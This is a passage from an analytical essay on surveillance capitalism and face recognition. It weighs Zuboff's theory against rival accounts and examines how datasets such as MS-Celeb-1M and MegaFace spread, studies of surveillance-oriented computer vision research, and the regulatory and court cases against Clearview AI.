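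AT&T's sale fits a theory about profit, but a court order is a different relationship because it would also bind a company that wanted nothing to do with surveillance. Foster and McChesney's economic explanation is also weaker than their history. Communist East Germany had no advertising industry and no surplus of unsold goods, yet its secret police kept files on millions of people. Governments evidently have reasons to watch people that don't depend on the economy.

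Lucas makes this point without relying on the theory of surplus. He describes the modern state as an information-gathering machine from the beginning. Officials used punch cards to help run the Nazi camps and the wartime internment of Japanese Americans. In the 1970s TRW, an aerospace and electronics company with close ties to the CIA, collected data on tens of millions of American consumers to sell to lenders. Lucas complains that Zuboff's book treats the state mostly as a follower of business that has some bad laws and needs better ones.

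Zuboff does give the state a role, arguing that the security services' desire for data protected the companies from regulation. In her 2022 paper she goes further, writing that since at least 2010 the Chinese state has deliberately developed digital technology for authoritarian rule and exported its systems to dozens of countries. That description is fair, but with it she concedes a good deal to Lucas. If a government can build such a system for its own purposes, surveillance capitalism is not necessary for digital social control, though companies may still make it cheaper or better.

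Lucas overstates the case if he means that the state explains everything. Military money paid for the early networks, but that does not explain why Google began to predict clicks in 2001. He is more persuasive about where the danger lies. A creepy advertisement matters little if the viewer can ignore it, but the knowledge behind it becomes frightening when its owner can track protesters or rank people who cannot refuse.

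### What users get in return

Market defenders dispute the idea that companies simply take users' data. They argue that people choose to use the companies' services, and the title of Rosen (2020), *Why We Choose Surveillance Capitalism*, also describes a choice. Zuboff denies that there is any real exchange. She calls the services "hooks" that lure users into extraction, in a passage that The New Atlantis singles out as the strongest statement of her claim.

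The economic case against Shoshana Zuboff begins with how much money people would want in return for giving up online services. To estimate this, Erik Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and Felix Eggers asked Americans whether they would go without a type of service for a year in return for a stated sum, and varied the sum. In *Using Massive Online Choice Experiments to Measure Changes in Well-being* (2019), they reported median values of $17,530 for search engines, $8,414 for email and $322 for social media. Since most people pay nothing for any of these, the figures suggest a large net benefit to users.

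These figures are rough, because the choices about search and email were hypothetical and people usually ask for more to give something up than they would pay to get it. Even a tenth of the search figure would be a large benefit, so the main problem is that the survey question compares having a search engine with having none. The relevant comparison is between a search engine that keeps a profile of its users and one that does not. A search engine can show a shoe shop's advertisement to anyone who types "shoes" without remembering what they typed last year. The survey doesn't measure how much of the $17,530 would disappear if every search engine worked that way.

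People may also use a service because everybody else does. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues studied this among university students in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023). On average, TikTok users wanted $59 to leave for four weeks while their fellow students stayed, but would have paid $28 for everyone, themselves included, to leave. The $28 suggests that many users would rather TikTok did not exist, although the $59 alone would make it look as if they benefit from it.

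Current Affairs' *Putting the ‘Capitalism’ in ‘Surveillance Capitalism’* (2021) makes a related complaint about Google's products. They are undeniably useful, but people who need them for work and education cannot really escape them, so calling this a trade of privacy for convenience ignores the lack of consent. The objection is strongest for services that a school or employer requires, and weaker for a voluntary photo app.

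The market defence works for some uses of face data but not others. Delta's passengers could see the camera, had an alternative and boarded slightly faster. A guest in the background of someone else's wedding photograph gets nothing from the company that copies it, and an estimate of what the photographer would pay for the website is not evidence that the guest agreed.

### Law and colonialism

Legal scholars have asked why companies were allowed to keep the data they took. Julie Cohen argues in *Between Truth and Power* (2019) that law helped to create the market in personal data. In practice, it treats the data as a raw material open to whoever collects it first, then lets the collector protect the results through contracts and trade secrecy. Amy Kapczynski develops this argument in *The Law of Informational Capitalism* (2020), a review of Cohen's and Zuboff's books. She thinks Zuboff neglects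 the legal rules behind private power and overstates the threat from behavioural control.

Cohen and Kapczynski correct the picture of companies moving into a lawless space. A face database is valuable partly because its owner can keep competitors out, and that requires law. Zuboff could accept most of this, since she blames legislators for the outcome. But if Cohen and Kapczynski are right, we should expect fairly mundane differences in consent rules or trade secrecy to change who collects faces and where.

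In *The Costs of Connection* (2019), Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias compare the taking of data with the colonial taking of land, which the colonisers also described as available for use. They call the present system data colonialism and include both Chinese and American companies in it. The comparison makes it easier to see that some people are much less able to refuse than others, which Zuboff's focus on consumers tends to obscure. Google's contractors, for example, looked for faces among homeless people in an Atlanta park.

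The analogy between data collection and colonialism has limits. Colonial powers took land by killing and enslaving people, and land taken from one community was no longer available to it, whereas data can be copied. Couldry and Mejias do not claim that the violence is the same, but without it the comparison explains less about how companies obtain data. It is more useful for predicting whose face data they will take.

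### Whether the theory fits faces at all

Zuboff's theory concerns forecasts of behaviour, but a company that sells police a name for a face is selling identification, which differs from a prediction product. The officer wants to know who was in the picture, and the answer is useful even if nobody can predict what that person will do next. A similarity score is a statistical estimate, but it estimates whether two pictures show the same person.

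The idea of behavioural surplus also fits face data awkwardly. People whose photographs a search company copies from the web may never have used its service, so there is no service use from which to measure a surplus. When a photo-sorting company trains a model on its customers' pictures, the practice is acceptable under Zuboff's distinction because it improves the service. But a police force could still use that model to recognise strangers, and the repurposing that worries her would then involve no behavioural surplus.

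One defence of the connection is that identifying people can help predict their behaviour. Once a shop's camera recognises a returning customer, the shop can add the visit to a record of earlier purchases and predict the next one. Face analysis already fits the theory, because an estimate of someone's mood can help determine which advertisement to show them. The theory therefore covers part of the trade in face data, but not obviously the part that leads to arrests.

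A further difficulty for the theory is that governments collected face photographs long before social networks existed. In the 1880s Alphonse Bertillon of the Paris police standardised the mugshot as one picture from the front and one in profile. Britain and the United States began to require photographs in passports during the First World War. Driving licences later gave many governments pictures of most of their adult population. These photographs are better reference images for face recognition than most of what people post online, because they are evenly posed and an official has already attached a name. A state with a good licence archive can buy an algorithm and search the archive without any pictures from social networks.

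Commercial data might still matter to that state in other ways. The algorithm's developer may have trained it on photographs from the web, and web pictures could add people missing from the archive, such as foreigners or people without a licence. But government set the system's purpose and supplied its core gallery.

### What each account predicts about face data

Most of these writers say little about face recognition, so the predictions below are inferences from their general arguments.

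| Account | Where faces should mainly come from | Who should mainly pay | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zuboff: surveillance capitalism | People using commercial services, without their knowledge | Advertisers and others who profit from forecasts | Most of the trade is in identification, using government photographs |
| Morozov: ordinary profit-seeking | Whatever source is cheapest | Whichever customer pays best | Companies keep collecting where they see no prospect of profit |
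| Doctorow: monopoly | Dominant platforms that users cannot easily leave | Advertisers, with governments also drawing on the data | Small companies in competitive markets collect just as freely |
| Foster and McChesney, Lucas: state power | Official archives and companies close to the state | Military, police and intelligence agencies | Private customers drive development, and agencies adopt it late |
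| Market defenders: voluntary exchange | People who knowingly accept a service in return | Businesses whose customers want the service | Most of the people pictured never agreed and gained nothing |
| Cohen and Kapczynski: legal rules | Places where law permits collection and protects the database | Any lawful buyer | Collection is much the same under strict and lax laws |
| Couldry and Mejias: data colonialism | People with the least power to refuse | Powerful companies and states | Well-protected people supply as many faces as anyone else |

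The accounts can overlap. Suppose a company copies portraits from social networks and sells searches to the police. Zuboff would focus on the social networks the faces came from, and Lucas on the police who pay for the searches. Morozov would expect any company to connect the two if doing so were profitable. Doctorow would ask why the portraits were all in one place.

The answer may also differ between training data and galleries, which are documented differently. Research papers usually name their funders and often describe their images. Police contracts name the seller and the price but may leave out where the seller got the face images.

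## Documentary evidence: face datasets, research papers and patents

Researchers who build face recognition systems usually report which images they used, because otherwise nobody could check their results. Their papers also name their employers, so an outsider can trace a collection of photographs from the website that hosted it to the laboratories that worked on it. These papers are good evidence of whether anyone asked the people pictured for permission, and fairly good evidence of which companies and armed forces obtained the pictures, but they almost never link the pictures to a camera system in actual use.

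The fullest records of this kind come from Adam Harvey, a researcher in Berlin, and Jules LaPlace, who worked with him on a project first called MegaPixels and now Exposing.ai. In *Origins and Endpoints of Image Training Datasets Created “In the Wild”*, Harvey (2021) explains that he reads the papers that cite a dataset and counts it as used only if the researchers must have downloaded the images, for example to train or test a model. He excludes passing mentions and the use of models that someone else had already trained on the images. This rule requires evidence of access to the images, which most of his claims depend on, but it misses any influence the dataset has through those already trained models.

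### The MS-Celeb-1M case

Microsoft Research released MS-Celeb-1M in 2016 for non-commercial research only. In *Microsoft Celeb*, Harvey (2021) describes the dataset as about 10 million images of nearly 100,000 people, gathered from the web, and a list of 1 million names. Microsoft supplied no pictures for 900,000 of the names and encouraged researchers to find their own.

The dataset was valuable partly because it held about 100 pictures of each person. A network needs several pictures of the same face to learn what stays constant when the light, the angle or the person's age changes.

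Most of the people in Microsoft's celebrity dataset were American and British actors, but Microsoft used the word "celebrity" loosely. Harvey found 69,219 images of 798 journalists, along with activists, artists and academics. The training data included 108 images of Evgeny Morozov and 104 of Cory Doctorow, two of Zuboff's best-known critics, neither of whom was asked for permission.

In April 2019 the *Financial Times* published an investigation that drew on Harvey's findings, and Microsoft took the dataset down within days. BusinessDay reprinted the newspaper's later report on the withdrawal. Microsoft told the newspaper that the site "was intended for academic purposes", that the employee who ran it had left, and that the company had retired the site because the research challenge was over. The people in the dataset whom the newspaper contacted did not know they were in it.

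By then, IBM, Panasonic, Alibaba, Nvidia, Hitachi and the Chinese companies SenseTime and Megvii had used the images, according to research papers. Microsoft's own researchers had used them too. Although the dataset's terms were non-commercial, Microsoft ran a competition on it in 2017. OrionStar, a Beijing company, won and advertised its win.

China's National University of Defense Technology answers to the country's Central Military Commission. Its researchers and Microsoft's co-wrote a paper that used the images to work out how light falls on a face, with possible uses in three-dimensional recognition. The two institutions co-wrote three papers on AI and facial analysis in 2018, according to a *Financial Times* count cited in Biometric Update's *Biometric surveillance raises ethics concerns for China-U.S. AI industry sharing*.

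### Zuboff's version against the records

The records confirm most of what Zuboff wrote about MS-Celeb-1M in her 2020 essay, but her claim that the US military used it is harder to confirm. The only military user Harvey names for the dataset is the Chinese university. His records of other datasets do include American defence bodies, so she may have conflated several cases.

The *Financial Times* listed Zuboff among the people in the dataset, along with the journalists Kim Zetter and Adrian Chen and the former trade commissioner Julie Brill. Harvey's table gives an image count for everyone whose pictures Microsoft distributed. It has no count for any of these four, whose names appeared only on the longer list.

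Researchers at SenseTime's joint laboratory with the Chinese University of Hong Kong searched the web for names from the list and collected about 7 million more images of another 285,000 people. Harvey thinks anyone on the list more likely than not ended up in some organisation's experiments. But the project he describes reached fewer than a third of the 900,000, so his estimate depends on what other groups collected.

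Zuboff's account is weakest on Xinjiang. She mentions two suppliers, SenseTime and Megvii, and both did use the images. Harvey identifies four SenseTime papers, including one on software that infers race and features such as narrow eyes or nose size, and he rightly warns that officials could use such software against ethnic groups. But the paper alone is poor evidence that SenseTime had an ethnic group in mind, because labels like "narrow eyes" also appear in CelebA, a standard collection of celebrity photographs that researchers use worldwide.

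Megvii may also have received many of the images through its online service. Researchers who built another dataset, Racial Faces in the Wild, uploaded faces from MS-Celeb-1M there to get a racial score for each. Harvey considers it highly likely that Megvii has a copy of the whole collection, which is plausible because the company's staff also published research using MS-Celeb-1M.

These records do not show what the companies put into the products they sold in Xinjiang, so they do not support Zuboff's later note about a graduation photo. A graduation photo is also an odd example for this dataset, which consists largely of publicity and event pictures of public figures, and Flickr photo albums would have been a better one.

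### Family albums and a count of 24 million

*MegaFace* (Harvey, 2021) traces one face dataset back to 2004, when the photo-sharing site Flickr opened. Flickr encouraged its users to choose Creative Commons licences, which let other people reuse a picture on stated conditions. In 2014, researchers released a collection of 99.2 million of these photographs. The researchers came from Yahoo (then Flickr's owner), Berkeley, a US national laboratory and a unit of In-Q-Tel, the CIA's investment arm. A year later, researchers at the University of Washington searched the collection for faces. They found 4.75 million, belonging to about 672,000 people, in the albums of 48,383 users, and named the resulting dataset MegaFace.

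The licences on 69% of the photographs barred commercial use. All the licences required users to credit the photographer, which MegaFace did not do. But a licence is a poor substitute for consent even when everybody obeys it, because the photographer grants it, not the people in the photograph, such as a bridesmaid in the background.

The *New York Times* reporter Kashmir Hill used a public records request to obtain a list of people who had asked to download MegaFace. The names include the Danish and Turkish police, the European police agency Europol, the camera maker Hikvision and Hoan Ton-That, the founder of Clearview AI. Harvey writes in his essay that several of these bodies "used" the dataset, but on his MegaFace page he describes similar entries as download requests. The second description is safer, because a police force might want the images only to test a product before buying it,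 or might never open the file.

IBM drew on the same Yahoo collection for Diversity in Faces, a set of about 1 million images. The company announced in January 2019 that it was sharing them to promote diversity in AI (Roberts, 2019, *Microsoft Removes Face Recognition Photos Amid Privacy Controversy*). The aim was reasonable, since more varied training images might narrow the demographic gap in false matches, but IBM took the images from the web without asking the people in them. Recognising members of a minority more accurately will lead to fewer wrongful accusations against them, but it also makes them easier to watch.

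In *Transnational Flows of Face Recognition Image Training Data*, prepared for the Munich Security Conference, Harvey (2021) counted more than 24 million images of about 1 million people in 30 public datasets for face recognition and face analysis. He calls the images non-cooperative, meaning that the people in them were not taking part in the research and had not explicitly consented. More than 15 million came from search engines, 5.8 million from Flickr, 2.5 million from the film database IMDb and nearly 500,000 from security cameras. He also found 8,428 images from the Flickr accounts of embassies and consulates, most of them American, including one of a data protection day at the US consulate in Munich.

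These sources fit Zuboff's theory only loosely. Security cameras account for about 2% of the images, and nearly all the rest came from websites anyone could visit, whereas her theory starts from private logs that a company keeps about its users. Yahoo comes closest to her description, since it passed on what its users had posted, but it gave the photographs away, as did other collectors. Morozov's explanation, that organisations take data from wherever it is cheapest, fits the sources better.

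### Who paid for the collections

Government money came early in several of these cases, as we would expect from Lucas's account of the state. In the 2012–13 academic year, researchers at the University of Colorado Colorado Springs pointed a camera with an 800 mm telephoto lens out of an office window and photographed students walking between classes. They photographed more than 1,700 people this way and used no customer data. Harvey lists the US intelligence agencies' research office, the Office of Naval Research and the military's Special Operations Command among the funders.

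Labeled Faces in the Wild, a 2007 set of 13,233 news pictures, began as a university project. It became the most widely used test in face recognition and later received money from the CIA and the National Security Agency.

*The Weaponization of Computer Vision* (Garcia and Katirai, 2026) examines private sponsorship of conferences on computer vision, the branch of AI that deals with images. Companies sponsor these conferences and also use them to recruit and show products. Garcia and Katirai listed 469 companies and research institutes that sponsored the three main conferences between 2004 and 2024, then searched the sponsors' websites, the news and six existing databases for military or surveillance work. They found documented ties to such work for 44% of the sponsors, and about 30% of those with ties did not disclose them publicly.

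The figure measures the share of the field's commercial audience that does some business with armies, police forces or others who carry out surveillance, but not how much business they do. A conglomerate with one defence product counts the same as a company that makes only defence products, although the dataset does record the difference. Garcia and Katirai looked at sponsorship because it is often impossible to trace a technology to a finished product unless an insider leaks the documents.

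### Why withdrawn datasets stay in use

Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021), in *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, examined nearly 1,000 papers that cite MS-Celeb-1M, Labeled Faces in the Wild or DukeMTMC. DukeMTMC contains videos of about 2,000 students at Duke University, recorded by eight cameras. Its author took it down in June 2019 and apologised to the students. In a blog post, *Facial recognition datasets are being widely used despite being taken down*, the same researchers report at least 135 papers that used the data and appeared after that date, many at leading conferences. Some of the experiments were probably finished before the takedown, since papers take months to appear, but the images clearly remained available.

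Copying is the simplest of several ways that images survive a dataset's withdrawal. MS-Celeb-1M reappeared on a file-sharing site in June 2019, and by 10 June people had downloaded it 44 times. Harvey later put the number in the hundreds.

Researchers also make derivatives, which are new datasets built from an old one. Racial Faces in the Wild is a derivative of MS-Celeb-1M. SenseTime paid for MegaAge, a version of MegaFace for studying age, and another group used MegaFace to make TinyFace, for recognising people in low-resolution pictures such as those from security cameras. A derivative has its own name and website, so it stays online when the original is taken down. In October 2019 a competition offered entrants cropped faces from MS-Celeb-1M, with prizes from two Chinese companies, Huawei and DeepGlint. The following month, Microsoft researchers published a paper that used MS-Celeb-1M,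 which Microsoft had withdrawn, and released a smaller version of the dataset.

Trained models are the hardest to recall. A model contains numbers derived from photographs, not the photographs themselves, so a laboratory can download one and adapt it for a new purpose without handling the original images. Harvey's rule excludes such cases because they do not prove that anyone acquired the images, so his counts understate how far a dataset's influence spreads.

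Taking a dataset down can make it harder to control. As Harvey told the *Financial Times*, copies of MS-Celeb-1M now circulate without the licence or rules that Microsoft had attached. Peng and colleagues argue for stewardship, in which creators continue to manage a dataset after releasing it. That might have helped with the derivatives, whose makers mostly publish under their own names, but it would do little about a company that keeps its copy without disclosing it.

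### How much of the research concerns surveillance

Two research teams have tried to measure the connection for the whole field, and their headline figures are 90% and about 6%.

The higher figure comes from *The Surveillance AI Pipeline* (Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues, 2023). *Nature* published the study in 2025, and a press release from Nature Asia (2025) gives the same main results. The team linked more than 19,000 papers from the leading computer vision conference between 1990 and 2020 to more than 23,000 patents that cite them. Six researchers then closely read a random sample of 100 papers and 100 citing patents and recorded what each was designed to extract data about.

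| Most specific target | Papers | Patents |
|---|---|---|
| Parts of the body, most often faces | 35% | 27% |
| Whole bodies | 36% | 38% |
| Places people use, such as homes, offices and streets | 18% | 16% |
| Other personal traces, such as preferences | 1% | 5% |
| Total extracting data about humans | 90% | 86% |
| Unspecified, such as "objects" | 9% | 13% |
| Only non-human things | 1% | 1% |

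The lower figure comes from Acharya, Langenkamp and Dunham's *Trends in AI Research for the Visual Surveillance of Populations* (2022), a study from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. They used a language model to find the tasks mentioned in papers' titles and abstracts, and counted six as visual surveillance: recognising faces, re-identifying a person across cameras, recognising actions, recognising emotions, counting crowds and detecting attempts to fool a face recognition system. About 14,000 of roughly 260,000 English-language papers from 2015 to 2019, or 5.5%, mentioned at least one of these tasks. Their summary gives a range of 5% to 8% across regions and years, but the figure for both the United States and the European Union in 2019 is 4%.

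Both results can be right because the teams counted different things. Kalluri and colleagues would include a paper on detecting pedestrians so that a car can brake, because it extracts data about human bodies. CSET's count would leave it out, because "pedestrian detection" is not among its 39 search terms. It would also leave out a paper on sharpening blurred images, even if the method worked equally well on wedding photos and security footage.

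General-purpose methods explain much of the gap. Acharya and colleagues found that common general-purpose tasks, such as object detection, appeared in roughly half of the papers from 2019. If they had counted all of these papers as surveillance, the surveillance share would have risen from about 5% to at least half. The samples differ too. Every paper that Kalluri's team read by hand had a patent citing it, and inventors are more likely to cite work with a commercial use.

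CSET's figure is a good starting point for estimating how many researchers set out to recognise or track people, though it is probably slightly too high because it includes face detection for tagging holiday photos. It is a poor guide to how much research *helps* surveillance, which also benefits from more general work. Acharya and colleagues themselves describe an influential 2019 paper on tracking people across cameras in a supermarket, in which most of the improvement came from general techniques for training neural networks.

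Kalluri and colleagues defend their broad definition on the grounds that the mere possibility of monitoring can have a chilling effect. If so, a technology that could be used to watch people matters even before anyone uses it that way. But a count of patents cannot test how people respond to the possibility of being watched. The team's better argument is that many authors write "objects" when they mean people. One paper never mentioned humans in its text but included "person" and "people", in tiny print, among the categories in a figure. CSET's method would miss a paper like that because it covers only titles and abstracts.

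### The fivefold rise

Kalluri and colleagues also report that the number of papers cited in surveillance patents rose more than fivefold between the 1990s and the 2010s. They used a computer search that counted a paper if at least one patent citing it contained any of 57 words or phrases.

Their figures show that the number of papers leading to surveillance patents rose both because inventors cited far more of the conference's papers and because a larger share of the cited papers led to such patents. In the 1990s, patents cited 664 papers, and 50% of these, about 330, led to a surveillance patent. In the 2010s, patents cited 2,327 papers, and 79% of these, about 1,840, led to one. If the share had stayed at 50%, the number would still have grown 3.5 times. The rest of the increase comes from the higher share, which is still a substantial shift, since the number of papers that led only to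 other patents grew by less than half.

How much the shift means depends on the word list. It includes "facial recognition", "prison" and "surveillance", but also "hand", "man", "office" and "recommend". A patent for a robot that passes a tool to a worker's hand would count. The team checked each word by reading ten patents that contained it, and dropped unreliable words such as "store", which usually referred to computer memory. Ten patents is a small sample, because even a word that was reliable in all ten could be misleading in up to about a quarter of the patents that contain it (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval).

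Other errors make the counts too low. The citation database misses about 22% of the links between papers and patents, and for some patents the team could search only the abstract. They conclude that their counts may be a lower bound. That seems too confident given that the list includes "office", though a stricter list would probably still show the rising trend.

Harvey notes that most research citing the 30 datasets came from China, and that DukeMTMC had more than twice as many citations from China as from the United States. By CSET's counts, Chinese institutions published about four times as many visual surveillance papers as American ones between 2015 and 2019, and 56% of all papers on re-identifying people. The DukeMTMC ratio of a little over two to one is therefore unremarkable and doesn't suggest a special Chinese interest in American faces.

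### What a citation proves

A paper in which SenseTime staff train a model on MS-Celeb-1M proves that the company had the images and used them in research. This is strong evidence because the researchers had no reason to invent it. It also shows that the images were used without consent, since nobody had asked the people pictured.

A company's paper that uses a public face dataset does not prove that its product depended on those images. Suppose the company's researchers invent a better way to train networks. To publish, they have to compare it with other laboratories' methods, so they test it on the public dataset everybody uses. The company's engineers might then apply the method to a much larger private collection and sell a product that uses the paper's idea but nothing learned from the public faces. They might also start with the public faces and add their own. The published paper would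 be the same in both cases.

Companies sometimes say that they used a dataset only to test a model. Harvey replies that testing and training are hard to separate, because developers use test results to decide what to change. His argument is strongest for what engineers call validation data, which they use for this purpose. But a developer who runs one final test and changes nothing has used the data only to measure the model's performance.

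Patents are not much better evidence of real-world use than research papers, because companies patent many things they never build. A Chinese patent application from 2018 describes experiments on MegaFace and reproduces some of its pictures, which shows that the inventors used the images and wanted legal protection for their method.

Closing the gap would require a different kind of document, such as a product's training records, a leak from an engineer or a contract that specifies the data. With access to the model, researchers can also sometimes tell whether it was trained on a particular picture by checking whether it handles that picture unusually well.

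### Whether the faces would have come from somewhere else

Even if a link were proven, it would still be unclear whether withholding the photographs would have made any difference, because much larger private collections existed. Harvey cites reports from 2017 that Google had more than 200 million face images of 8 million people and that Facebook had over 500 million of 10 million people. By these figures, Facebook's collection was about 50 times the size of MS-Celeb-1M and covered 100 times as many people.

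Chinese suppliers could not simply take Facebook's pictures, but they had other sources. SenseTime's partners in Hong Kong gathered 7 million images by searching the web. A government could share its identity photographs, and a supplier with street cameras collects new faces every day. An identity archive is more useful as a gallery for matching faces than for training, because it may have only one or two pictures of each person.

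Some Chinese algorithms have low false match rates on Chinese faces, probably because their developers trained them on many such faces. Those faces cannot have come from MS-Celeb-1M, which consists mostly of American and British actors. The dataset therefore seems to have been convenient rather than necessary, particularly for the systems in Xinjiang.

Public datasets may have mattered more for the methods they helped researchers develop than for the faces they contained. They gave hundreds of laboratories the same images and a common benchmark, and they let newcomers compete with companies that had their own photographs. Without them, progress might have been slower and more concentrated in a few large companies and states. Nobody has measured by how much, and a delay of a year or two would not have kept the technology from police forces for long.

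Researchers now have some alternatives to taking pictures from the web. In 2025 Sony AI published the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark, which contains about 10,000 images of nearly 2,000 people who consented and were paid. That is enough to test a system for bias, but it is a thousandth of the size of MS-Celeb-1M. Computer-generated faces can fill a dataset of any size. In *Vec2Face*, also from 2025, Haiyu Wu and colleagues trained recognition models on such faces, and on some tests these models did better than models trained on a real dataset of the same size. However, the researchers had trained their face generator on photographs of real people collected from the web.

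## Company cases: what courts and regulators found

Companies choose what their researchers publish, but courts and regulators can make them hand over emails, contracts and customer lists. Legal cases therefore show more clearly how photographs that people shared for one purpose were used for another, and who paid. A ruling made after both sides have argued is stronger evidence than a regulator's complaint, and many companies settle complaints without admitting the allegations.

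### Laws that depend on purpose

Under the purpose limitation principle in the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation must collect personal data for a specified purpose and may not later use it in a way incompatible with that purpose. Britain kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU. Compatibility depends partly on how close the new use is to the old one, what people would expect and how the new use could affect them. A photo-printing firm could probably use a customer's pictures to trace a fault in its printers, but not to build a face database for the police.

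The GDPR has a stricter rule for organisations that use biometric data to identify people, which requires one of a short list of justifications, such as explicit consent. An ordinary photograph becomes biometric data only when software turns the face into something like a template, so the stricter rule applies at the step that makes the photograph searchable. Another justification on the list is that people have "manifestly made public" the data themselves. Friends, employers and newspapers post many of the pictures on the web, which limits how useful this justification is to a company copying faces from it.

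The most important biometric privacy law in the United States is a state law, the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008. Before a private company collects biometric data, it must tell people in writing what it is collecting and why, and get their written agreement. The law covers fingerprints, voiceprints, eye scans and scans of the face or hand, according to the law firm Sidley's note *Seventh Circuit Limits Potential Damages Under BIPA, Holds 2024 Amendment Applies Retroactively* (2026). People can sue a company themselves for $1,000 if it was negligent, or $5,000 if it was reckless or acted deliberately.

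Illinois weakened the law in 2024 by limiting each person to one recovery, however many scans the company took. For someone who clocked in by face 500 times a year, that could reduce a claim from $500,000 to $1,000. In April 2026 a federal appeals court applied the limit to cases already pending. The law also exempts contractors while they work for state agencies, which leaves a large gap when a company's customer is the police.

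The EU's AI Act bans some uses even if people consent. Since February 2025 nobody may build or expand a face recognition database by untargeted scraping (automated copying) of faces from the internet or security cameras. The Act also bans software that infers race, political opinions, union membership, religion or sexual orientation from biometric data. It bans emotion recognition at work and in schools, except for medical or safety reasons. The emotion recognition ban doesn't cover a shop that reads its customers' moods, though the GDPR still applies to it. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the Act's duties for high-risk systems but left these bans in place.

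### How Clearview built a gallery from the web

Clearview AI, founded in New York in 2017, is the clearest case of personal photographs becoming a police tool. According to *In re Clearview AI* (Hamilton, 2026), an opinion for the federal appeals court in Chicago, the company copies photographs from public websites, including social media, and computes a template for each face. A customer uploads a picture of an unknown person and gets back other pictures of that person, with links to the pages they came from. Those pages may reveal the person's name, and sometimes their friends, religion or politics.

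Clearview AI's gallery grew from 3 billion images in early 2020 (Fortune, 2020) to 20 billion two years later (IAPP, *Clearview AI now features 20 billion facial images*, 2022). By mid-2024 it had reached 50 billion, and police had run 2 million searches, according to the company's chief executive (Biometric Update, *Clearview facial recognition searches double, database reaches 50B images*). Biometric Update's company profile, *Clearview AI*, now lists more than 70 billion images.

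All these numbers come from Clearview and count images, not people. With the same algorithm and threshold, a search today would return about 23 times as many false matches as in 2020 because the gallery has grown.

Clearview, a small company, took these pictures from websites that had left them in public view, without buying them. Facebook, Google and Twitter all sent it letters in 2020 demanding that it stop. Zuboff's theory would instead lead us to expect the large platforms to profit from passing on what they know.

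### Who pays for the searches

Clearview's early customers included private businesses. Fortune named Walmart and the National Basketball Association, and the department store Macy's became a defendant in the American lawsuit. Clearview stopped serving private customers by May 2022, when it settled a separate privacy case with the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). The settlement helped leave the government as the company's main market by barring Clearview from giving private parties access unless it complies with the Illinois law. Hamilton writes that Clearview has since served only federal and state agencies and their contractors.

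Immigration agencies have become important buyers of Clearview AI's facial recognition tool. In September 2025, the investigations arm of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) signed a $9.2 million contract with the company, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Reported: ICE contracts with Clearview AI*. Biometric Update's *ICE, FBI expand facial recognition use to protest investigations* reports a $3.75 million award that month, which may be the first payment under the same contract. The award extended ICE's use of the tool to investigations of attacks on officers.

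US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) agreed to pay $225,000 for 15 Clearview AI licences for intelligence staff, or $15,000 each, according to FedScoop's *CBP to strengthen ‘tactical targeting,’ ‘counter-network analysis’ with Clearview AI*. For about the cost of two analysts, the agency can search a face gallery that it could not easily have built. According to CBP's inventory of AI systems, the agency takes no enforcement action solely on the tool's leads. This rule is sensible, but officers could still choose whom to investigate based on a wrong lead.

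Other buyers include US Army special forces. In June 2026, the State Department was moving to buy licences for the Colombian police. On 1 December 2026, House Democrats were questioning Clearview and 11 other technology suppliers to the Department of Homeland Security about their contracts and safeguards, according to International Business Times UK's *Palantir, Clearview AI, and 10 Other DHS Tech Firms Face Questions* (2026).

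These contracts prove one version of the claim that face data reaches states, since government staff can search a company's gallery of web photographs. A Minnesota court filing describes an actual search in the case of Isaac Sant, one of 15 people charged after federal investigations into protests. ID Tech Wire's *Court filing details Clearview AI use in Minnesota protest investigation* (2026) reports that a search with a photograph from the department returned at least a dozen images, including some from demonstrations. Some showed a different man, and the department's databases then linked them to Sant.

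The filing shows how an old picture can end up in a protester's government file, but not that the search led to the charges. FOX 9's *Federal agents used facial recognition tech to compile protestor photos* notes that the agents did not state in their reports why they pulled the pictures or what they used them for. Sant's lawyer knew of only two uses of AI in the operation and was asking the court to make the government disclose the rest.

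### What Canada, Europe and Britain decided

Four Canadian privacy commissioners investigated Clearview together and published their findings in 2021. According to the Ontario Bar Association's *Scraping the Surface*, they found that Clearview had collected people's data without the necessary consent and that its purpose was not reasonable or appropriate. The company left the Canadian market during the investigation, Energeticcity.ca reports in *Clearview AI loses B.C. appeal of findings over facial recognition privacy breaches* (2026).

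British Columbia's privacy commissioner ordered Clearview AI to stop offering its facial recognition service in the province and to make its best efforts to stop collecting residents' face data and delete what it had. The province's Court of Appeal upheld the order in February 2026, according to Carters' *B.C. Court of Appeal Upholds Privacy Order Against Clearview AI* (2026). Clearview has asked the Supreme Court of Canada to hear a further appeal, and the court's docket for *Clearview AI Inc. v. Information and Privacy Commissioner for British Columbia* lists the company's reply to the commissioner in June 2026.

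"Best efforts" is a weak requirement, but a stronger one might be impossible to obey. Clearview cannot simply remove everyone from British Columbia, because a photograph often doesn't show where the person in it lives.

European regulators imposed larger penalties. Italy, Greece and France each fined Clearview €20 million in 2022. France added €5.2 million the next year because the company had ignored its order, and the Netherlands imposed €30.5 million in 2024. The fines total €95.7 million, and there is no sign that Clearview has paid any of them. The company has no EU office that the authorities could act against. In October 2025 the Austrian campaign group noyb filed a criminal complaint against Clearview and its managers, which could affect the managers if they travel to Europe. In *60 miliard tváří*, the Czech journalist Vlačihová describes the case as a test of Europe's tools for enforcing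 the GDPR and says the test is not going well.

In Britain, the argument has mostly been about whether the regulator had the power to act. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) fined Clearview £7.5 million in May 2022. A tribunal overturned the fine in 2023 because Clearview's customers were foreign police and security agencies. In October 2025 a higher tribunal reversed that ruling, accepting three of the regulator's four grounds, according to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025). The higher tribunal sent the case back for a decision on whether Clearview had broken the law.

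Clearview appealed again before that could happen. The Court of Appeal heard the case on 19–21 October 2026 and had published no judgment by early December. Rijo (2026), in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*, sets out the issues. British law reaches a foreign company if its processing relates to monitoring the behaviour of people in the UK. The judges must decide whether Clearview monitors people, whether its processing relates to monitoring by its customers, and whether serving foreign governments puts it outside the law anyway.

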